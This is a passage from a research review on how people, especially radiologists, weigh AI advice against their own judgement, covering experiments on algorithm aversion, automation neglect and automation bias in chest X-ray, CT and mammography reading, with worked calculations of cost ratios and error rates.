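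A further problem is that the MRI case is worded so that only misses count as errors. In the scenario, the student manages a large hospital where either a program or doctors will read the scans of 100,000 patients with brain conditions. Success means recognising every life-threatening symptom immediately, and a wrong decision could, in an extreme case, kill a patient. A program that flagged every scan would therefore succeed.

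The percentages describe the whole service, not each patient. If misses occur independently, a 70% chance of no misses among 100,000 patients implies an average of about 0.36 misses, and a 60% chance implies 0.51, both of which are very low. But a student might imagine that a faulty program would make the same mistake on thousands of scans, while doctors' mistakes would be scattered. The experiment specified the chance of failure but not how many misses a failure would involve, so a student who chose the doctors to avoid a mass failure wasn't necessarily irrational about the patients, even though the choice reduced the student's own expected pay.

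In *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) describe the mixture of services as a major weakness and try to remove it. All 150 students in this follow-up faced the same business decision and chose between a management consultant with a 60% success rate and a program with a 70% success rate. A success paid €1. For half the students, the decision would hardly affect the company's profits, while for the rest, failure threatened its survival.

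The share of students who chose the program was 82.7% when the consequences were minor and 69.3% when they were serious. This difference narrowly misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.056). Filiz and colleagues put more weight on the 99 business students, for whom the figures were 88% and 64% (p = 0.008). Subtracting them from the totals shows that the share among the other 51 students rose slightly, from 70% to 79%. Business students may have taken the story more seriously, or the strong result in that subgroup may be partly due to chance.

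These experiments and Bizer's are also less independent than they look. Overlapping teams ran them with students from one university, and the follow-up took place in the same laboratory during the same two weeks as Bizer's.

### What could pull people in opposite directions

Bizer's students risked only their own money, but the threat of losing it still led some of them to choose the human. This fits poorly with the idea that people trust an AI with their own money but not with someone else's life. The business follow-up also fits poorly, because nobody's life depended on the decision. A proper test of the idea would keep the task the same and change only who suffers from an error.

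| Experiment | Who suffers from an error | Information about accuracy | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegating to an assistant | Participant | Evidence that the AI was better | Gain or loss framing |
| Investing earned money | Participant | Exact chances | Gain or loss framing |
| Six services | Imaginary customers, passengers or patients | Exact chances for the whole service | Type of service |
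| Business decision | Imaginary company | Exact chances | Seriousness |

In the last two experiments, participants also lost the chance of a bonus if the service or decision failed, but the bonus was no larger when the story was more serious. Choosing a person could therefore cost them the same small amount whether the story involved a bland meal or a death.

Participants' beliefs about accuracy offer a better way to reconcile some of the results. In the formula above, a larger L favours the algorithm only if g is positive, meaning that the participant believes the human fails more often. If a student privately thinks doctors miss fewer tumours than a program does, g is negative, and making a miss more serious strengthens the case for doctors. Students in the weather case may have accepted the 70% figure because they knew forecasters use computers, while those in the MRI case had less reason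 to accept it. Filiz and colleagues acknowledge that the stated rates may not have matched students' expectations. Asking students for their own estimates of the two success rates would test this explanation.

The business follow-up and Bizer's experiment each used a single task, so the two groups within each study should have held the same beliefs about the algorithm. Beliefs could explain those results only if students ignored their doubts when little was at stake, perhaps because 70% was so obviously the larger number, but acted on those doubts when failure seemed serious.

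Real hospitals don't have reliable figures, such as 70% and 60%, for comparing an AI with a person. The special issue's introduction summarises a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in which people making high-stakes decisions may never learn whether a machine is better than they are. One reason is verification bias, which arises when people find out the truth only in some cases. For instance, a biopsy soon shows whether a recalled patient has cancer, but a tumour in a patient sent home may stay hidden for years.

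Blame could also matter by raising D. A manager who let a program read the scans might expect to be held responsible for a death in a way that a manager who relied on doctors would not. If a death matters 100 times as much to the manager as a bad meal, and the manager believes the program is better, the fear of blame would have to grow more than 100-fold to reverse the choice. None of the four experiments measured blame or made participants justify their choices, although some participants may have imagined having to. An experiment could test this by varying whether participants must defend their choice after a failure. Experiments with mock jurors measure how much blame people actually assign.

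Even a participant with accurate beliefs and no fear of blame may have good reason to reject an AI that is more accurate overall. Suppose that in 100 patients a program makes 20 misses and 10 false alarms, while doctors make 5 misses and 35 false alarms. The program is right 70% of the time and the doctors 60%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the program's errors do 210 units of harm and the doctors' errors do 85. The doctors are the better choice whenever a miss is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm. An experiment that gives participants only one success rate for each option can't distinguish this caution from algorithm aversion.

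## Radiologists reading chest X-rays with and without AI

Radiologists' decisions can reveal how much worse they consider a miss than a false alarm. When they check a chest X-ray for pneumonia, a miss sends the patient home untreated, and a false alarm leads to needless antibiotics. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021) used 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the Veterans Health Administration, which treats US military veterans, to estimate how many times worse radiologists consider a miss. AI played no part in the study, so the estimate reflects the radiologists' own caution.

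Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. The radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. If diagnosis rates varied only because some radiologists feared misses more than others, those who diagnosed more patients should have missed fewer cases.

### Separating skill from caution

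Comparing radiologists in this way is fair only if they had similar patients. In an emergency department, which radiologist reads an X-ray depends largely on when the patient arrives and who is free, so the assignment is close to random. Chan and colleagues checked this and found that the patient characteristics most closely related to misses did little to predict which radiologist read the X-ray.

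False alarms are hard to observe, because once a patient takes antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia. Misses are easier to observe, and the study counts one when an undiagnosed patient returns within 10 days and is diagnosed with pneumonia. This overlooks patients who recovered on their own, and it may include some who fell ill after the X-ray.

The difference between two radiologists' false alarms can still be calculated. Let P be the share of patients a radiologist diagnoses, M the share with a missed pneumonia, and S the share who really have pneumonia. Correct diagnoses are S − M, so the share of false alarms is

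F = P − (S − M) = P + M − S.

With near-random assignment, S is the same for radiologists A and B, and it cancels when we compare them:

F_B − F_A = (P_B − P_A) + (M_B − M_A).

If A diagnoses 9% of patients and misses 0.5%, while B diagnoses 12% and misses 1.5%, then B has 4 percentage points more false alarms and 1 point more misses. A difference in caution can't explain this, because changing the action threshold only trades one error for the other, so B must be worse at reading X-rays. The same conclusion holds if B diagnoses slightly fewer patients than A, as long as the increase in misses is larger than the drop in diagnoses.

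To measure skill and caution separately, Chan and colleagues fitted a model in which each radiologist gets a noisy signal of the patient's condition and diagnoses pneumonia when the signal is strong enough. Each radiologist sets the cutoff according to how bad they consider a missed case compared with a false alarm. Skill is the correlation between the signal and the patient's actual condition, and it averaged 0.85, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th.

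The average cost ratio was 6.71, which implies an action threshold of about 13%. The 10th and 90th percentiles were 5.60 and 7.91, which correspond to thresholds of about 15% and 11%. These ratios are well below the 16 to 45 that Herzog inferred for emergency physicians triaging trauma patients, perhaps because a patient with untreated pneumonia can usually return for care.

### Why weaker radiologists diagnose more

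The table shows the effect of skill alone in a model of this kind. The model assumes that 5% of patients have pneumonia, that every radiologist has a cost ratio of 6.71, and that patients' conditions and radiologists' signals follow bell curves.

| Correlation of signal with condition | Diagnoses per 1,000 patients | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 93 | 5 | 48 |
| 0.85 | 108 | 10 | 68 |
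| 0.76 | 115 | 15 | 80 |

All three radiologists care equally about misses and diagnose pneumonia at the same 13% probability. The weakest can't rule it out as often as the others, so more patients stay above the threshold. That radiologist diagnoses the most patients and still misses the most cases, which is the pattern in the veterans' data.

A radiologist of average skill with a cost ratio of 7.5 would also diagnose 115 patients per 1,000, but would miss 9 cases instead of 15. So a high rate of positive diagnoses doesn't prove loss aversion, or even unusual caution. If we also know how many cases a radiologist misses, we can estimate the cost ratio, but not how much of it comes from loss aversion.

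Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes. Aversion to misses also mattered, and it tended to be stronger among less skilled radiologists.

A hospital could do harm by telling radiologists who diagnose a lot to diagnose less. If the weakest radiologist in the table diagnosed only 93 patients per 1,000, like the best one, there would be 19 fewer false alarms and about 3 more misses. If a miss counts as 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm, the extra misses slightly outweigh the false alarms avoided. Chan and colleagues likewise found that forcing radiologists to the same diagnosis rate could do harm, while improving their accuracy could bring much larger gains. An accurate AI might improve their accuracy if they can combine its information with their own.

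### Adding an AI's predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and 33 took part through a hospital group in Vietnam. The cases came from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. Radiologists always saw the X-ray and, depending on the experimental condition, might also see the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both.

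Every radiologist worked under several of these conditions, which reduces the effect of differences in skill. The largest group read X-rays from different patients under each of the four conditions. The Vietnamese group read X-rays from the same 60 patients under all four, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. Another 35 radiologists read X-rays from 50 patients, first without AI and then with it.

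The AI was CheXpert, an academic system from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each of several conditions and did not use the clinical history. Its accuracy is a poor guide to what newer systems can do, but radiologists' responses to it may still be informative. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a patch of lung that looks too white) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

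Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the experimenters asked five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai to assess every patient, and counted a condition as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. An "error" here therefore means a disagreement with expert opinion. The results held up under other definitions of the standard, including one restricted to cases where the experts' verdict was clear.

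CheXpert ranked patients more accurately than 78% of the radiologists did. Seeing its predictions narrowed the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18%. But the radiologists' accuracy didn't improve on average, and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, however, brought their probabilities 4% closer to the experts' verdicts.

The average combines gains and losses. Radiologists did better with AI when it gave a confident all-clear, meaning it was nearly certain that a condition was absent, and worse when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. The AI gave too few very high probabilities to say much about confident flags.

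### Two mistakes in combining evidence

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists' probabilities with those of somebody who combined the same evidence correctly. Bayes' rule says how to do this. Express the radiologist's own probability as odds, so that 10% becomes 1 to 9, then multiply by the strength of the AI's evidence. In logarithms, multiplication becomes addition, and the model allows each part to get too much or too little weight:

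log(final odds) = b · log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d · log(own odds).

A radiologist who updates correctly gives full weight to the AI's evidence (b = 1) and to their own judgement (d = 1), with the strength of the AI's evidence adjusted for anything they already know. The radiologists had a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.87, so they gave the AI far too little weight relative to their own judgement, which Agarwal and colleagues call "automation neglect". If the AI's evidence should multiply the odds by 10, a b of 0.26 reduces the multiplier to 1.8. A radiologist who starts at 10% and gives that judgement full weight then moves to 17% instead of 53%.

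Giving the AI too little weight can't by itself make a radiologist's decisions worse. A radiologist who does this adjusts their judgment in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever the advice changes their decision, the new decision is the right one. The harm comes from a separate mistake, treating the AI's evidence as independent of the radiologist's own when both come from the same X-ray.

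For example, suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 40% chance of an opacity, while the AI's prediction is 30%. Most patients don't have an opacity, so the radiologist takes 30% as a warning and raises the estimate. But the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow and is lower than the radiologist's, so the right response may be to lower the estimate. When the AI's predictions were between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, while correct updating would have lowered them.

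The table groups the readings by what the model predicts for a radiologist who ignores this overlap. The error is the average distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the radiologist's probability and the experts' verdict.

| Predicted effect of the AI | Share of readings | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | 24.7% | −0.111 |
| Could help or harm | 53.8% | +0.033 |
| Harms | 21.5% | +0.043 |

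The three changes, weighted by their shares of readings, add up to almost exactly zero. The AI's predictions helped radiologists in a quarter of readings, but losses in the rest cancelled out that gain.

This is a problem with beliefs, like the confusion about error rates that Ugarov and colleagues found, and does not involve loss aversion. It can still produce false alarms, because a radiologist who wrongly raises an estimate from 25% to 35% may cross the threshold for ordering a test.

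### Inferring the cost ratio from follow-up decisions

The radiologists gave a probability for each condition and also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Having both answers makes it possible to infer a cost ratio more directly than from diagnosis and miss rates. If a radiologist typically starts recommending follow-up once the probability exceeds p*, the formula for the action threshold gives

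cost ratio = (1 − p*) / p*.

Actual decisions don't follow a fixed threshold exactly, so the statistical model lets the threshold vary randomly from case to case. The median radiologist treated a miss as twice as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to a threshold of 33%. In the veterans' data, a miss counted as 6.71 times as bad, which corresponds to a threshold of 13%.

Part of this gap could come from the medical conditions studied, since following up an enlarged heart may be less urgent than treating pneumonia. The experiment also used past cases, so a miss would harm nobody. The methods differ too, because Chan and colleagues calculated probabilities from patients' outcomes, whereas Agarwal and colleagues used the probabilities radiologists stated. If radiologists state a 33% chance of illness for patients of whom only 13% are ill, the same behaviour gives a ratio of 2 using the stated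 probability and about 6.7 using the outcomes. So neither figure should count as the value that radiologists place on a miss.

Researchers could use the same kind of data to test whether thresholds shift with the AI's recommendation, as McLaughlin and Spiess propose, by estimating the threshold separately after high and low AI predictions.

### What the bonus rewarded

Some of the radiologists could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy. Their chance of winning it fell as the average squared difference between their probabilities and the experts' verdicts grew. This rule penalized underestimates and overestimates equally, so a radiologist who said 20% when the condition was present lost 0.8² = 0.64 points, as did one who said 80% when it was absent.

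That was a sensible choice in this experiment. Under squared error, a radiologist who believes the probability is 20% does best on average by reporting 20%. The only possible outcomes were $120 or nothing, so anyone who prefers more money should maximise their chance of winning, whatever their risk aversion or λ. The bonus depended on the probabilities and not on the follow-up recommendations, so radiologists were free to apply their own cost ratio to the recommendations.

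The bonus made no statistically detectable difference to the AI's effect. The Vietnamese radiologists, who were not paid, performed about as well as the others. Professional habit may matter more than money to radiologists, so their weak response to incentives doesn't tell us much about the online participants in the experiments on stakes.

### Who should read the X-ray?

If radiologists combine evidence badly, a hospital might do better to give each case to either the AI or a radiologist, not both. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide cases for airspace opacity, using the AI's prediction to assign each one. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and treated a miss as twice as bad as a false alarm.

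The best way to use radiologists and AI depended on the dollar cost of a miss. If a miss costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case, because a radiologist's time costs more than the errors it would prevent. If a miss costs enough, radiologists should be involved in about half of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists updated correctly on the prediction, it would be best to show it to them in most cases once misses became expensive.

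The stakes matter here even though the cost ratio stays at 2, because doubling the cost of both errors raises the value of a second opinion but not the radiologist's $10.

### A pilot with planted errors

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) chose the AI's mistakes themselves instead of using the ones a model like CheXpert happened to make. They recruited six radiologists, all of whom are also among the paper's authors, and used a cover story to conceal the study's purpose until it was over. One radiologist realized the cover story was false, which left five for the analysis.

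The radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times between September 2020 and January 2022, at least a month apart, and said whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. A researcher simulated the AI by labeling each X-ray "normal" or "abnormal", with 78 correct labels, 4 false all-clears and 8 false flags. The radiologists were told that the system's accuracy score was above 0.85, which was typical of published systems at the time.

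The first reading had no AI. The radiologists believed that the AI's result would stay on file in two of the other readings and would be deleted in one. In the last reading, flagged images also had a box around the suspicious area. The table gives the estimated error rates on the 12 X-rays with wrong labels, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Condition | Misses (4 X-rays, false all-clear) | False alarms (8 X-rays, false flag) |
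|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% (0.4–16.0) | 51.4% (19.4–82.3) |
| Result deleted | 26.7% (17.7–38.1) | 80.5% (59.0–92.2) |
| Result kept | 33.0% (21.5–46.9) | 86.0% (67.5–94.8) |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% (9.4–39.6) | 80.5% (52.7–93.8) |

The increases are large, but with five radiologists, each miss percentage is based on 20 decisions and each false-alarm percentage on 40. All the increases were statistically significant except the rise in false alarms in the box condition, which fell just short (p = 0.052).

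### Why cautious radiologists still missed tumours

Without AI, these radiologists sent about half of the eight healthy patients for a CT scan and missed almost none of the four tumours. They seem to have been quite willing to accept false alarms to avoid misses. Fear of a miss didn't protect them against a wrong all-clear from the AI, and their misses rose to between a fifth and a third.

One explanation is that they used the advice sensibly. The pretend AI cleared 4 of the 45 patients with cancer and 37 of the 45 without, so an all-clear should divide the odds of cancer by about 9. A radiologist with the average cost ratio from the veterans' data orders a scan when the probability of cancer is above 13%. If the AI's errors are independent of the radiologist's, that radiologist should order a scan after an all-clear only if they judged the probability to be above 58% from the X-ray alone.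 At 40%, for example, they should order a scan without AI but not after an all-clear. After a flag, they should order one if their initial estimate was above about 3%.

So a radiologist with a high, constant cost ratio and no loss aversion can still make many more errors of both kinds on the images the AI gets wrong. The advice is worth having only if it helps enough on the 78 images the AI labels correctly. When the result stayed on file without a box, wrong labels led each radiologist to make about 1.2 more misses and 2.8 more false alarms. At a cost ratio of 6.71, correct labels would have to prevent the equivalent of about 11 false alarms per radiologist to make up for this. The radiologists were more accurate on correctly labelled images with AI than without it.

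I doubt that sensible updating is the whole explanation. The radiologists had found the four tumours almost every time without AI, so probably few of them looked borderline. They also didn't know the AI's exact error rates or how many patients had cancer. An all-clear from the AI may have made them search less carefully. If so, a high cost ratio offers little protection, because a radiologist who hasn't noticed the tumour has no reason to think the probability of cancer is above the threshold.

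Results from the box condition give some support to this idea. The box appeared only on flagged images, so images with false all-clears looked the same with or without it. Yet radiologists missed fewer findings on those images in the box condition (p = 0.04). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes saved effort on flagged images and left more attention for the rest. But the box condition always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same X-rays for the fourth time, so practice could also explain the improvement.

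Keeping the result on file made radiologists slightly more likely to agree with the AI after either output. False alarms after a false flag were 86.0% when the result was kept and 80.5% when it was deleted (p = 0.03), a difference of about two decisions in 40. Misses were 33.0% when it was kept and 26.7% when it was deleted, but this difference was not significant. If the record had only made radiologists more afraid of missing a tumour, they should have ordered more scans after an all-clear too. The estimates suggest they ordered fewer, which fits a reluctance to contradict the AI on record. That reluctance could come from worry about legal liability. The experiment carried no legal risk, so the effect might be larger in practice.

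These results seem inconsistent with the automation neglect in the larger experiment. With a b of 0.26, an all-clear of this strength would raise the cutoff only from 13% to 21%, and it seems unlikely that so many of these tumours fell in that narrow range. The presentation may explain the difference. CheXpert's predictions were shown as percentages, while in the pilot an experimenter read "normal" or "abnormal" aloud for every image. The pilot also measured only what happened when the AI was wrong, and a radiologist who gives advice too little weight on average may still follow it in some of those cases.

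### Flags and all-clears in routine use

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies a commercial AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, on CT scans. The study took place in a US hospital system, where the radiologists' decisions affected the care of real patients. The hospitals introduced the AI between August 2019 and July 2022. The data run from the years before its introduction to 2024 and cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists.

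Radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's flags and 97% of its all-clears. They diagnosed a clot on only about 10% of scans, so an all-clear is much more likely to be right than a flag, and a radiologist should accept a larger share of all-clears under most weightings of misses against false alarms. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that radiologists were unafraid of misses, even though rejecting a flag and accepting an all-clear both risk one. In every 1,000 scans, radiologists rejected about 17 flags and diagnosed a clot despite about 16 all-clears, so the two kinds of disagreement were about equally common.

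Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and 12% by the second, while they continued to overrule only 2–3% of its all-clears. These rates and their change over time measure agreement with the AI, not error. Radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them so carefully. If they were checking less carefully, false alarms would lead patients to take blood thinners for clots they didn't have. The overall rate of diagnosis and patients' mortality hardly changed after the AI was introduced.

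Averages again hide large differences between radiologists. Even after five years, some rejected half of the AI's flags and others almost none. Radiologists who opened the AI's preview image for about a quarter of flags agreed with 91% of them. Agreement was 81% among those who opened it much less or much more often. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who opened it less were ignoring the AI, while those who opened it more were examining its flags critically.

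Later scans provide some evidence about who was right, though only 3.8% of patients had another within 30 days. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot and the AI had not, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot on 54% of the repeat scans. Some of the original diagnoses were probably false alarms, as we would expect from radiologists who give heavy weight to misses. In other patients, treatment may have cleared a real clot before the second scan. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the near-random assignment of patients to radiologists to estimate how the AI affects radiologists' diagnostic skill and the weight they give to each type of error.

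## Breast screening: rare cancers and the AI's all-clear

In the hospitals that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, about one scan in ten showed a clot. Breast screening is a harder test, because the women have no symptoms and very few have cancer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the figure at three or four per 1,000 women screened in North America. A radiologist who reads 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) a day would see about one cancer a week. The radiologist could miss a cancer only on that mammogram, but could raise a false alarm on any of the others.

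### Why rare cancers go unnoticed

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises a laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

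Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the same effect among specialists. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the workload of 14 breast radiologists at a US hospital, which raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers.

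The two settings differed in prevalence, and the radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should, if anything, have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

It may seem odd that doctors miss more cancers where a miss could kill somebody. But a reader who weighs costs correctly should also miss more when cancer is rare. Call the strength of the evidence in an image the number of times more likely it is to look that way if the woman has cancer than if she doesn't. Recall is the cheaper choice when this exceeds

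(1 − prevalence) / (prevalence × cost ratio).

At a cost ratio of 99, when half the women have cancer, evidence with a strength of only 0.01 is enough to justify a recall, so the reader should recall nearly everybody. At a prevalence of 1%, the strength must be 1. Recall is justified at a 1% probability of cancer in both cases, but reaching that probability takes evidence 99 times as strong at the lower prevalence.

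The radiologists' behaviour changed much less than that. If the evidence follows bell curves, their error rates imply that they demanded about twice as much evidence in the clinic as in the laboratory. That corresponds to a cost ratio of about 1.7 in the laboratory and 80 in the clinic. Either real patients made them far more cautious, or they adjusted too little to the change in prevalence. Either way, the extra misses don't show that they had stopped worrying about missing cancers.

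Some of the misses may also have come from less thorough searching. If the radiologists had only become more reluctant to recall, false alarms should have fallen from 27% in the laboratory to about 10% in the clinic. They fell only to 20%, which was not a statistically significant change. With 50 healthy cases, chance could explain much of the difference between the expected 10% and the observed 20%.

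### An AI tuned for screening

For *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) used 758 old screening mammograms from a Swedish hospital, half of them from women who had cancer. Three breast radiologists, two of whom co-wrote the paper, read them without AI and then with it at least six weeks later. They followed the Swedish procedure of two readings and a discussion of suspicious cases.

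| Reading | Cancers found | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study, with AI | 75% | 86% |

The study radiologists seem to have noticed how common cancer was, although nobody told them. Without AI, they found more cancers than the original readers and raised many more false alarms. Using the AI moved their decisions back towards the screening standard, because its cutoff matched the false-alarm rate of an average screening radiologist. With AI, they raised 71 fewer false alarms and missed 23 more cancers than without it. That is an improvement only if a miss is less than about 3.1 times as bad as a false alarm.

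Most of the changes followed all-clears. In the two reading positions, radiologists changed from "suspicious" to "normal" 66 and 102 times, but from "normal" to "suspicious" only 2 and 4 times. This was partly because the AI flagged far fewer mammograms than the radiologists did, so it rarely gave them a reason to change from "normal" to "suspicious". Still, the radiologists were willing to drop their own suspicions, and 57 of the 168 they dropped were about women who had cancer.

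The chance that a woman has cancer despite the AI's all-clear depends on how common cancer is in the group being examined. In this sample, 24% of the women the AI cleared had cancer. In ordinary screening, with 6 cancers per 1,000 women and the same error rates, the figure would be about 0.2%. A radiologist could reasonably defer to the all-clear in screening, but shouldn't have done so in this sample at a cost ratio of 10, unless the mammogram itself looked reassuring.

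### Marks, messages and silence

Melina Kunar, a psychologist at the University of Warwick, has studied computer-aided detection (CAD), an older name for software that points out suspicious findings. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) tested whether warnings prevent overreliance on CAD. They ran three experiments, each with 40 people with no medical training in reading mammograms. The aid marked suspicious areas with a red box. When an image contained a cancer, the aid marked the right spot 60% of the time, the wrong spot 20% of the time, and nothing 20% of the time. It also marked a quarter of the healthy images.

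In the first experiment, half the participants read that the aid was helpful, and half read that it could cause them to miss a cancer. This mild warning made no difference. In the second experiment, the instructions were stronger. One group read that the aid was accurate and that they should use it, and the other read that it was often wrong and that they should ignore it. When half the images showed cancer, the group told to ignore the aid had fewer misses and fewer false alarms on the images it got wrong.

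The third experiment repeated these instructions at a prevalence of 10%, with 1,000 images per person and 39 people in the analysis. The warning again reduced false alarms after wrong marks (p = 0.005) but had no detectable effect on misses. Kunar and Watson think the warning couldn't overcome people's tendency to stop searching early and demand more evidence when targets are rare.

A careful search of the unmarked images was much less likely to find a cancer when prevalence was lower. Cancers were present in 20 of the 95 unmarked images (about one in five) in the second experiment, where prevalence was 50%, and in 20 of 695 (one in 35) in the third, where it was 10%. The share of marks that correctly located a cancer also fell, from 57% to 20%, which gave participants more reason to doubt the marks. A warning that an aid is unreliable may therefore be more useful against false alarms than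 against misses when cancer is rare. With about 20 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest reduction in misses.

Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the boxes with written messages beside the image. Their 152 participants, recruited through a university research panel, had no medical expertise and took part for course credit. Each read 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. The aid recommended recall for 20 of those 30 and for 90 of the 270 healthy images.

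| Experiment | Participants | Message recommending recall | Message on other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | "Cancer Present" | None |
| 2 | 39 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| 3 | 38 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | 36 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

Participants missed more cancers when the aid commented on every image than when it commented only on suspicious ones (p = 0.007). The difference between misses after an all-clear and misses after a flag was also larger when the aid commented on every image. The aid in Experiment 1 led to the fewest misses, and false alarms were similar in all four.

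An explicit all-clear added no information. In every experiment, 10 of the 190 images without a recall message contained a cancer, so the chance of cancer was 5.3% whether the AI showed "Cancer Absent" or no message. Someone who only wanted to minimise the harm from errors would have treated the two alike. In Patterson and Kunar's data, however, participants were less willing to report a cancer after an explicit all-clear. McLaughlin and Spiess's model could explain this, because a written all-clear gives the reader a recommendation to contradict, while the absence of a message may not. Patterson and Kunar had expected people to search less thoroughly after reading that there was no cancer, and the result doesn't rule that out.

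The comparison calls for caution because it is between separate experiments, none of which included a group without an aid. In Experiment 2, participants also unexpectedly missed more cancers after "Cancer Likely" than when the aid gave no message, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why.

Wiczorek and Meyer's students, by contrast, were especially suspicious of all-clears. But half of their images contained a target, and they could buy a second look. Kunar's participants rarely saw a cancer and had no financial reason to treat a miss as worse than a false alarm.

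### What radiologists make of error rates

Exact error rates might prevent misses even if verbal warnings don't. Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, tested whether radiologists can use such figures. They recruited 28 radiologists at two conferences, only three of whom specialised in mammography. In each of 20 problems, the radiologists were given the prevalence of cancer, the CAD system's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, and its verdict on a mammogram they couldn't see. They then estimated the chance of cancer.

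The radiologists' estimates were too high by an average of 30 percentage points, and whether the prevalence was 0.5% or 5% had no detectable effect on them. The radiologists took the false-alarm rate into account after a positive result but not after a negative one. The table gives the correct answers for a prevalence of 5% and a sensitivity of 95%.

| False-alarm rate | Chance of cancer after a flag | Chance of cancer after an all-clear |
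|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 5% | 5% |

The false-alarm rate matters after an all-clear because an all-clear tells us little if the aid detects 95% of cancers but also flags almost everybody. But ignoring the false-alarm rate does little harm when the aid is reasonably good. Some of the radiologists were even right to ignore it, because their hypothetical aid detected every cancer, so an all-clear ruled cancer out.

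The more serious mistake was that radiologists still gave those patients some chance of having cancer. Ugarov and colleagues' subjects made the same mistake when they bought protection after an all-clear that couldn't be wrong. If radiologists were this pessimistic in practice, they would recall too many of the women the AI cleared. Yet Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' readers dropped many of their own suspicions after an all-clear. So radiologists' estimates about a mammogram they haven't seen may not predict well what they do when they read one.

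### Does experience protect against a wrong suggestion?

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues studied this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), which the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* covers. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they told the radiologists came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

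| Radiologists | Correct ratings, AI right | Correct ratings, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but when the AI was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high, which would tend to cause false alarms. The figures don't show how many misses the AI caused, because a rating can be one step off without changing whether the woman is recalled. The radiologists also never rated the mammograms without suggestions, so some of the images with wrong suggestions may have been harder to rate.

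In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, very experienced readers resisted false flags on brain scans. They rated 63% of the scans as unremarkable both with and without a false flag, while inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without one and 23% with one. Each group made only 30 such readings per condition, and the results for false flags do not show whether readers would resist a wrong all-clear.

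Warnings and explanations didn't help much either. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, had 92 radiologists assess 15 mammography examinations. Some saw maps of suspicious areas, and others watched a video about the limitations of AI. The radiologists tended to follow the AI's suggestions, right or wrong, even with these aids. This is consistent with Kunar and Watson's finding that mild warnings have little effect, and extends it to professionals.

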